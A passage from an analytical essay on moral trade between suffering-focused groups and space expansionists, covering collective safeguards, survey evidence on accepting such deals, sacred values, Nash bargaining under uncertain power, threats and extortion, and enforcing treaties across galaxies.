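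The same arithmetic works for safeguards. Suppose that each of the million galaxies would contain 1 unit of suffering, and that each owner would give up a thousandth of their galaxy's value to remove one unit of suffering anywhere. The usual safeguard reduces the value of an owner's galaxy by 2% and removes 0.9 units of suffering, which is worth only 0.09% to them, so no owner would adopt it alone. But a binding agreement is worthwhile for each member once 23 owners join, because 23 × 0.09% is slightly more than 2%. If owners cared a thousand times less about suffering, about 22,000 of them would still be enough.

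Forethought's main model has 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them. Each person wants some ordinary comforts, cares quite a lot about having simulations of themselves, and cares very slightly about the shared good.

| Who decides | Ordinary comforts | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
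| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The people in this model have the same values in every row. They value a dollar's worth of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, so at least 5 billion of them have to cooperate before the shared good gets any money. Forethought thinks real ratios in the thousands or millions are quite plausible. A suffering-focused party might therefore achieve more by helping settlers reach an agreement than by making them care more about suffering, and it could save its galaxies to buy out the people who don't care at all.

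Each owner would rather let everyone else adopt the safeguard, because an owner who stays out saves 2% and loses only 0.09%. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs removes this temptation, but then one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it takes effect when 90% have signed, each owner will sign only if their signature is likely enough to be decisive, and in a large population it usually isn't. Offering signers a small payment if the contract fails doesn't help much, because people who stay out are hoping it will succeed without them.

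Advanced technology might also let people avoid paying by editing their own values. Someone who expected such a contract could stop caring about suffering beforehand. The organisers would have no reason to ask that person to pay, and suffering would still fall by as much as the original person wanted. But everyone has the same incentive, so there might be nobody left who wanted the contract. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary scheme that solves these problems, and it prefers a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. No government can collect taxes across billions of light years, so a safeguard that depended on a government would probably have to become law before the settlers left.

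Settlers have a reason to stay out if they treat their own choices as evidence of what a vast number of similar strangers elsewhere in the universe will do. They then can't expect to benefit from the strangers' staying out unless they stay out too. This reasoning applies even to a dictator, but only if the dictator accepts a disputed theory of rational choice and believes the strangers exist.

Forethought is also uncertain about what people will want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and they rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they thought. If settlers behave like this, they won't spend more on preventing suffering even if a contract makes it a million times cheaper, although the money they already spend could go further.

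Suffering-focused parties can't assume that settlers would agree on the right thing either. Settlers might jointly punish wrongdoers excessively. Forethought also notes that a group with a shared concern may be easier to threaten, which could be particularly bad for people with downside-focused views. Settlers might also turn large parts of space into nature preserves. Forethought lists this among the disappointing outcomes because it gives empty space a value of zero, but a strict negative utilitarian would consider it close to ideal.

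### Whether people would accept such deals

A deal that would benefit both sides may still disgust people. Pelc tested this with two survey experiments on more than 4,300 Americans in 2024, an election year. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they and another person were each about to give $100 to opposing political causes. A friend suggested that they both give the money to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital. 86% accepted when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73% accepted when they were pro-choice and pro-life.

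Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. The second experiment took place in the last days of the presidential campaign and included only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 people). The money would go to public parks, which few people feel strongly about. Even so, 83% accepted. Strong partisans accepted less often than moderate ones (78% against 88%), but how partisan the other person was made almost no difference.

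When Pelc asked the first group for their main reservation, the most common answer was that Taylor might not keep the bargain. In the abortion version, 256 of 1,122 people chose this, while 189 thought people shouldn't make deals about moral or political beliefs and 140 felt they would be betraying their own beliefs. Pelc had also told some participants how members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal. Instead it made them less willing to trade, especially those who believed in strict moral rules. Suffering reducers should perhaps avoid comparing their proposals to political vote trading.

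The results are encouraging, but an imaginary $100 is a very small stake. Taylor's deal is also unusually easy to accept, because neither side has to help the other's cause or put up with anything it hates. A suffering-focused party that cedes a galaxy, however, has to allow some suffering there that it could have prevented. Its negotiators would also probably resemble the strong partisans more than the moderates.

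Pelc also warns that moral trade becomes harder when people's opinions all line up along one political divide. A vegetarian and a campaigner for free software can easily make a deal because neither cares much about the other's issue. If concern about suffering in space became partisan, suffering reducers and expansionists would have less to trade.

Some values may not be for sale at all. Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to exchange it for money or other ordinary goods, and *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* notes that some researchers identify sacred values by asking people whether they would ever compromise on them. Most of us seem to have a few. In an auction described in *The price of your soul*, participants could ask for up to $100 to sign away a personal value. They sold some values and refused to sell others, and most often they either asked for $1 or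 refused to sell at any price.

Offering a larger payment for a sacred value can make things worse. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues, but some also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify it. Among the settlers, 46% said this about giving up land.

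Each participant responded to one of three imaginary peace deals. In one experiment, the basic deal required the settlers to give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who had only a strong preference, as an economist would expect. Among those with sacred values, it increased anger and support for violence, even when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity. But a symbolic sacrifice by the other side softened their reactions, though it brought them no material gain and didn't make them more confident that the deal would work. Among Palestinian students with sacred values, for example, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger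 or disgust. A more recent review, *What Sustains Wars*, likewise warns that trying to buy off devoted opponents could backfire.

Sacred values could cause trouble on both sides, although a negotiation about distant galaxies might be much calmer than the violent conflict over people's homes in these experiments. Strict negative utilitarians should in theory accept any deal that reduces suffering, but many people come to suffering-focused views because they feel that no one should bargain over agony. Some expansionists feel the same way about humanity's future in space. Offering them more galaxies in return for fewer rights there could be as insulting as offering the settlers money for their land.

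Tomasik notes that people are more willing to give up something sacred in return for something else sacred. Expansionists could therefore renounce torture everywhere, while suffering reducers renounce any attempt to stop people from settling space. Such a treaty might be easier to sign than one that values agony at 5 galaxies, even if both led to the same 98 units of value and 10 units of suffering.

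## What happens if no deal is made: bargaining power, threats and enforcement

In the 100-galaxy example, a treaty that puts safeguards everywhere gives the expansionist 98 units of value and leaves 10 units of suffering. Both sides would sign it, because without it there would be 95 units of value and 95 of suffering. But the no-treaty figures assume that the suffering-focused party would keep its 5 galaxies empty. If the outcome without a treaty were different, one side or the other might refuse to sign.

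Suppose there are 100 galaxies to divide and 5% of people hold suffering-focused views. Their bargaining power depends on the rule that applies if talks fail. If each group gets its proportionate share, they control 5 galaxies. If the majority decides, they control none. If settling any galaxy requires everyone's consent, they can keep all 100 empty.

| Rule when talks fail | Expansionist's value | Suffering | Response to full safeguards (98 value, 10 suffering) |
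|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate shares | 95 | 95 | Both sides accept |
| Majority decides | 100 | 100 | The expansionist refuses, since it would lose 2 |
| Everyone must consent | 0 | 0 | The suffering-focused party refuses, since suffering would rise by 10 |

Under majority rule, the suffering-focused party badly wants the treaty but has nothing to give up in return. It has to rely on its expertise and on whatever concern for suffering the expansionists already have. Forethought lists majority rule among the possible obstacles to moral trade, because a majority can ban things that a minority values highly even when the majority hardly cares about them.

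If the suffering-focused party could veto expansion, it could get almost any terms it liked. But a strict negative utilitarian party would already get its best outcome by using the veto, so it would have no reason to deal unless the expansionist could prevent suffering somewhere else.

Trade is easiest when each side can partly block what the other wants. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and helps the government pass several major bills in return for the one policy the senator cares about most. The senator's vote is worth that much to the government only because the bills would fail without it.

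### A contest with an uncertain outcome

Suppose the two sides fought to the end, and the party opposing expansion had a chance *q* of keeping all 100 galaxies empty. Usually *q* would be more than 0 but less than 1. On average, the fight would produce 100 × (1 − *q*) units of value for the expansionist and the same number of units of suffering.

The expansionist prefers full safeguards to this contest if *q* is above 2%, and the suffering-focused party prefers them if *q* is below 90%, so between those limits both would rather sign the treaty than fight. The 2% limit assumes that the expansionist has linear values. If its values instead follow the satiable curve *n* / (*n* + 0.01), where one galaxy provides 99% of the maximum, it would accept full safeguards to escape a contest that it had only about a two-in-a-million chance of losing. The safeguards would barely reduce the value it gets,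 while losing would leave it with none.

Opponents sometimes fight even when a compromise would leave both better off. Tomasik imagines two evenly matched bull seals fighting over 100 females when they could take 50 each and avoid injury. He cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their chances of winning to a war. Real opponents may disagree about those chances, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

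The two parties can disagree widely about *q* and still reach a deal if safeguards reduce the expansionist's value only slightly. If the reduction is 2%, an expansionist who thinks *q* is 1% would accept safeguards on up to half the galaxies, which would satisfy a suffering-focused party that thinks *q* is at most 45%. If the reduction is 20%, the same expansionist would accept safeguards on only 5% of galaxies, and a suffering-focused party that puts *q* above 4.5% would rather fight.

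### The Nash bargaining solution

Many deals may be better for both sides than a contest, and the two sides will disagree about which to choose. The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways of reaching a solution. One is to list the properties a solution should have and show that only one candidate has them all. The other is to model the negotiation itself as a game and work out how it would end.

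Suppose *q* is 1%, so that a contest would produce 99 units of value and 99 of suffering on average. If the suffering-focused party gives up the contest, the expansionist settles all 100 galaxies and puts safeguards on some of them.

| Galaxies with safeguards | Expansionist's gain | Reduction in suffering | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 26 | 0.48 | 22.4 | 10.8 |
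| 40 | 0.20 | 35.0 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 44.0 | 0 |

The product is largest at about 26 galaxies. The figures are the same for a party that has no chance of winning a contest but holds one galaxy for certain and cedes it.

In general, the Nash solution lies halfway between the least coverage the suffering-focused party should accept and the most the expansionist would accept. If safeguards remove a proportion *r* of the suffering and a proportion *c* of the value, the fraction of galaxies with safeguards is

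*f* = ½ (*q*/*r* + *q*/*c*)

up to a maximum of 1. With *r* at 90% and *c* at 2%, it reaches the maximum when *q* is about 4%.

A party with 5 galaxies therefore gives up all 5 in exchange for safeguards everywhere. The two sides gain 3 and 85 units, for a product of 255. If the party gave up only 2 galaxies and still got safeguards on the other 97, the gains would be 0.06 and 85.3, for a product of about 5.

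The Nash deal is the same for every *q* from about 4% to about 82%, so more power within that range doesn't get the party a better deal. Above that range, the deal leaves some galaxies empty. When *q* is 90%, the expansionist settles about 55 galaxies, all with safeguards. The deal lowers expected suffering from 10 to 5.5 and raises the expansionist's expected value from 10 to 54.

The parties can use the solution without a common scale for comparing happiness with suffering. If someone measured suffering in units half the size, every product in the table would double, but the largest would still be in the same row.

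But outcomes other than the Nash solution can also be stable. Tomasik points out that once one side has firmly demanded any division that benefits both, the other can do no better than accept it, because asking for more would ruin the deal and asking for less would be pointless.

### How far bargains follow power

Tomasik says that compromises are unfortunately weighted by power, rather than giving everyone the equal say that most people consider fair. He sums this up as "might makes right". In his example, deep ecologists have an 80% chance of defeating animal welfarists, and each side values complete victory at 100. Fighting is then worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists, while the Nash bargaining solution gives them about 88 and 34. The welfarists gain more from the deal than the ecologists do, but they still end up with far less, however good their arguments are.

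Power determines the starting point for bargaining, but the cost of safeguards strongly affects the outcome. The next table shows the share of galaxies that get safeguards under the Nash solution.

| Chance of blocking expansion | Safeguards cost 2% | Safeguards cost 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 4% | 100% | 12% |
| 10% | 100% | 31% |
| 33% | 100% | 100% |

A suffering-focused party with a 1% chance of winning could therefore improve its position either by becoming four times as powerful or by finding safeguards that use fewer resources. Research that cut the share of resources needed from 20% to 2% would increase coverage from 3% to 26%, even if the party gained no power.

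Bargaining power also changes over time, so a party has to decide when to settle. Tomasik compares this to the owners of a young company deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that on the stock market. Tomasik expects concern about wild animals' suffering to grow, so he wouldn't accept small concessions now.

That advice suits a weak party better than a moderately strong one. Suppose *q* is 5% today and will later be either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. If the party settles now, 10 units of suffering remain. If it waits, either 77 or 10 units will remain, an average of 43.5, so it can lose a lot by waiting and gain nothing. But if *q* is 1% today and will later be either 0 or 2%, waiting makes no difference on average. In that case, the party should wait if *q* is more likely to rise than fall.

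Forethought gives a reason why early bargains might be easier. Many people today would get most of what they want from a fairly small amount of extra wealth. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be for things they can always use more of, and those wants will be much harder to satisfy. A suffering-focused party might therefore get safeguards now by offering ordinary comforts, but have to give up galaxies for them later.

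### Rival solutions and third parties

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal both would accept. When the suffering-focused party holds 1 galaxy, the result is again safeguards on about 26% of galaxies. When it holds 5, the result is about 74% instead of 100%, because full safeguards would give that party nearly all of its largest possible gain and the expansionist only about three fifths of its own.

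The forum post *Gains from trade* tries to account for power more directly. Its example is a galaxy-spanning republic negotiating with a slug that owns at most one leaf. To keep the slug from getting too much, the post scales each side's gains by how much that side would value complete control over the other's decisions, and maximises the sum. In the 100-galaxy example, this rule puts safeguards everywhere if the suffering-focused party holds 5 galaxies. If it holds only 1, the expansionist gets that galaxy too and adopts no safeguards, which leaves the suffering-focused party worse off than if it had refused to negotiate. Commenters found similar cases in which a tiny difference in resources decides who gets everything.

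Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, rejects bargaining solutions that can leave someone worse off than with no deal. That seems right for a suffering-focused party too, since it could hardly agree in advance to a method that might increase suffering. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, partly because it follows from more natural principles and more models of negotiation support it.

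With three or more parties, the disagreement point is harder to identify because some of them may make a deal without the others. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goals. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, but this cuts the third player's payoff to 5, so the third player would be foolish to hold out for 15.

A suffering-focused party could make the same mistake. Suppose two expansionists would block each other's access to 40 of the 100 galaxies unless they reach an agreement. The party may expect only 60 galaxies to fill up if it refuses to negotiate, but the expansionists could agree to fill all 100. To prevent this, the party might offer one of them a better deal than the other can.

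### Offers and threats

A party has a reason to worsen the other side's no-deal outcome if doing so strengthens its own bargaining position. Game theorists call the no-deal outcome the threat point when each side has chosen what it would do without a deal purely to get better terms. In an example from Treutlein, two players would get 3 each if they pursued their own goals, but bargaining from the threat point gives one 4.75 and the other 2.5. Treutlein thinks rational parties should refuse to give in to coercion, and so shouldn't use a coerced baseline to judge whether a deal benefits them.

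Forethought suggests a way to tell threats from ordinary offers. In its example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. A genuine concession, by contrast, should leave the other side at least as well off as if the party making it had never existed.

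An offer to stop obstructing the expansionist doesn't pass this test. Without the suffering-focused party, the expansionist would have settled all 100 galaxies without safeguards and gained 100 units. The treaty gives it 98, which is better than a contest with a 5% chance of losing everything but worse than having no opponent.

But ceding 5 galaxies doesn't pass either, because the expansionist would also have had those galaxies if the other party had never existed. On a literal reading of the test, anyone who claims a fair share of a common resource is an extortionist. The expansionist fails too, because there would be no suffering in any of the 100 galaxies if the expansionist had never existed, and even the treaty leaves 10 units of suffering. Only offers that add something new clearly pass, such as advice on how to avoid a disaster that the expansionist also fears.

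*Gains from trade* suggests a more forgiving test, based on whether a proposal makes the status quo better or worse. If the suffering-focused party is already campaigning against expansion because it believes expansion is harmful, the expansionist should be glad the party can promise to stop. If the party would start a campaign only to get something in return for ending it, the expansionist should wish the party couldn't make such a proposal.

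The second test is better for this purpose, because people who sincerely oppose a project have to be able to settle with its supporters. Under this test, a party can legitimately offer to stop obstructing expansion if it would have obstructed it even without expecting anything in return. The same rule applies to expansionists. An expansionist who plans to use a painful algorithm because it works well can fairly ask for something in return for giving it up, but one who chose the algorithm because they expected someone to object cannot.

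The test is hard to apply because it depends on motives that the other side can't see. Ord calls the general problem counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul has to believe that Victoria wouldn't have increased her donations anyway. Even they may not know what they would have done, and no contract can settle it. Ord thinks the problem is smallest for short deals between friends who trust each other's sincere judgement. A treaty about the next ten billion years would be very different from such a deal.

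A mistake of this kind may do the suffering-focused party little harm. If it cedes 5 galaxies to an expansionist who would have used safeguards everywhere anyway, suffering rises only from 9.5 to 10. The expansionist could lose 2 units by making concessions to prevent a campaign that would never have happened.

Ord treats extortion as a problem of perverse incentives. For instance, a person who gives animals no moral weight could start eating meat just to be paid to stop. Insurance similarly makes people more careless. Ord accepts that these incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doesn't expect them to make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed the offers were making things worse.

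This is a reasonable answer about offers, since people can stop paying once they see what their payments encourage. It is less reassuring about threats, because someone might carry out a threat even if the target refuses to pay.

### Why suffering-focused parties are especially exposed

A suffering-focused party cares about what others do with their resources, so anyone with resources can make the world worse by its standards. A hermit who wants only a quiet moon is much less exposed, because nothing that happens in another galaxy matters to him. A total utilitarian also cares about distant suffering but, unlike a strict negative utilitarian, thinks enough happiness can outweigh it.

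The amount of resources involved can be small. In the 100-galaxy example, the treaty reduces suffering by 85 units. Suppose that resources used to deliberately cause suffering produced 1,000 times as much as ordinary settlement. Less than a tenth of one galaxy devoted to this would cancel that reduction, while the expansionist would still have almost all of its 98 units of value.

For this reason, Forethought thinks even a small risk of someone carrying out threats could greatly reduce the expected value of a future in which many groups bargain. If bad things count for much more than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of its resources. Threats that nobody carries out can also do damage, because people with good values may be less willing than others to make threats and could lose most of their resources by giving in to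 them.

Cooperation can increase the risk of threats, since a group with a shared concern may be easier to threaten. Forethought doesn't expect this to leave the people threatened worse off on balance by their own values, because they also gain from cooperating. Downside-focused people might be an exception, since they bear the risk but get less of the benefit. If settlers agree to fill a million galaxies with flourishing civilisations, a strict negative utilitarian gains nothing from the flourishing. The balance is better if the settlers agree on safeguards, which even a strict negative utilitarian wants.

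A suffering-focused party therefore has an unusually strong interest in a general rule against threats, and it should be careful not to weaken that rule. It might win an extra concession by exaggerating how much trouble it could cause, but it would also help make extortion normal, and it is the easiest party to extort. Other parties have reasons to support the rule too. Forethought finds that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to threats being carried out, and concludes that preventing this is worth a lot of effort even if it requires sacrifices. Researchers have published little about how to prevent threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely.

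### Keeping the bargain

Even a fair treaty exposes the suffering-focused party to a further risk, because it has to carry out its side first. It gives up its galaxies once and probably can't get them back after settlers arrive. The expansionist has to maintain the safeguards for as long as anyone lives there, and could always gain 2 units by dropping them.

If the party cedes 5 galaxies in return for full safeguards, it gains if the safeguards work more than about 5.6% of the time. For a civilisation that lasts ten billion years and would cause suffering at a steady rate, that is about 560 million years. If a permanent breakdown is equally likely in every century, the chance per century has to be below about one in 5.6 million. No human institution has come close to that standard. But keeping 5 galaxies empty for ten billion years would also require an institution to guard them, so refusing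 to trade doesn't avoid the problem entirely.

Among the ways people enforce promises on Earth, Ord mentions inspecting receipts, ending a deal when the other side stops cooperating, and placing money in escrow, where a third party holds it and anyone who breaks the agreement forfeits it. A large enough deposit can deter cheating even if cheating is hard to detect. In the 100-galaxy example, if cheating would gain the expansionist 2 units and has a 10% chance of discovery, the deposit must be worth more than 20 units, about a fifth of everything the expansionist hopes to gain. The suffering-focused party could also open its galaxies one at a time, as the expansionist shows that its safeguards work. This gives the expansionist a reason to keep to the agreement until it receives the last galaxy.

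After that, much depends on the expansionist's character. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it won't damage anyone's reputation, one should break it whenever that has better results. Someone who believes that breaking promises is wrong in itself makes a more reliable partner. This counts against strict negative utilitarians as well as total utilitarians. An expansionist might reasonably worry that negative utilitarians would resume their opposition as soon as they saw a better chance of winning.

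Distance makes bargaining harder. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster. Representatives of the most distant members, sent as digital signals, would take 55 million years to arrive. He calculates that the congress could still hold about 10,000 rounds of talks in a trillion years, though he accepts that the expansion of space might reduce the number. A congress for the Milky Way alone could hold a round about every 100,000 years.

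The delay might be tolerable by itself. If news of a breach took 55 million years to reach the centre and the reply took as long to come back, the breach would last 110 million years, or about 1% of ten billion years. The bigger problem is that the reply might have no effect. Tomasik suggests requiring each galaxy to prove at the next congress that it hadn't interfered with its inspectors, but doubts that anyone could verify the proof. Even if the congress discovered that one faction had eliminated the others in some galaxy, it might have no police force that could put things right. And the accelerating expansion of space will eventually cut most galaxies off from one another completely.

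Some philosophers think that parties can cooperate without any contact, provided they reason in similar ways. Oesterheld explains this in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* with a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Each of 20 people can either take $5 or give every other player $2. They can't communicate, and each player gets $5 more by taking the money, whatever the others do. Each player gets $5 if everyone takes the money and $38 if everyone gives. Players who know that they all think alike may conclude that they should give, since their own choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

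Oesterheld then imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it. With the same resources, this person can either prevent a bit more suffering or do 100 times as much good by the values of people who want happiness and art. In a distant part of the universe, an art lover may face the opposite choice, in a world full of interesting things but also of misery. If the two reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to support art is evidence that the art lover will relieve suffering.

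This kind of cooperation requires no inspection, but it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on whether suitable partners exist. Treutlein adds that it isn't clear what the disagreement point should be when nobody is negotiating. In one of his models with two kinds of values, the gains shrink roughly with the square of the probability that each side assigns to others having the opposite values. Oesterheld doesn't expect the idea to matter much between people on Earth, who have better evidence about one another's behaviour. It could give the inhabitants of isolated galaxies a reason to keep an old treaty, but only if they still reasoned in much the same way.

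A division of space agreed before anyone sets out might not last, because minds would have to keep the same goals for billions of years while they continued to learn and change. Tomasik considers this very hard to achieve in complex artificial intelligences, and expects that galaxies without contact might develop different beliefs and values and eventually come into conflict. Such changes could also make some settlers more compassionate than the treaty requires. But the safeguards take up 2% in every generation, and settlers who no longer understood their purpose would be tempted to drop them.

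Forethought is more hopeful, suggesting that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that parties wouldn't need to trust each other. If settlers could build the safeguards into machines that nobody could alter, the suffering-focused party could cede its galaxies with much less fear. Forethought and Tomasik disagree about whether a civilisation can bind its own successors, a technical question that nobody can yet answer.

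Unbreakable contracts would also have a serious drawback for a suffering-focused party, because technology that makes promises credible could make threats credible too. A threat works only if the victim believes the other side will carry it out. The party would therefore want any treaty that relied on such contracts to ban threats from the start. Forethought isn't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be acceptable to everyone, or that it would last.
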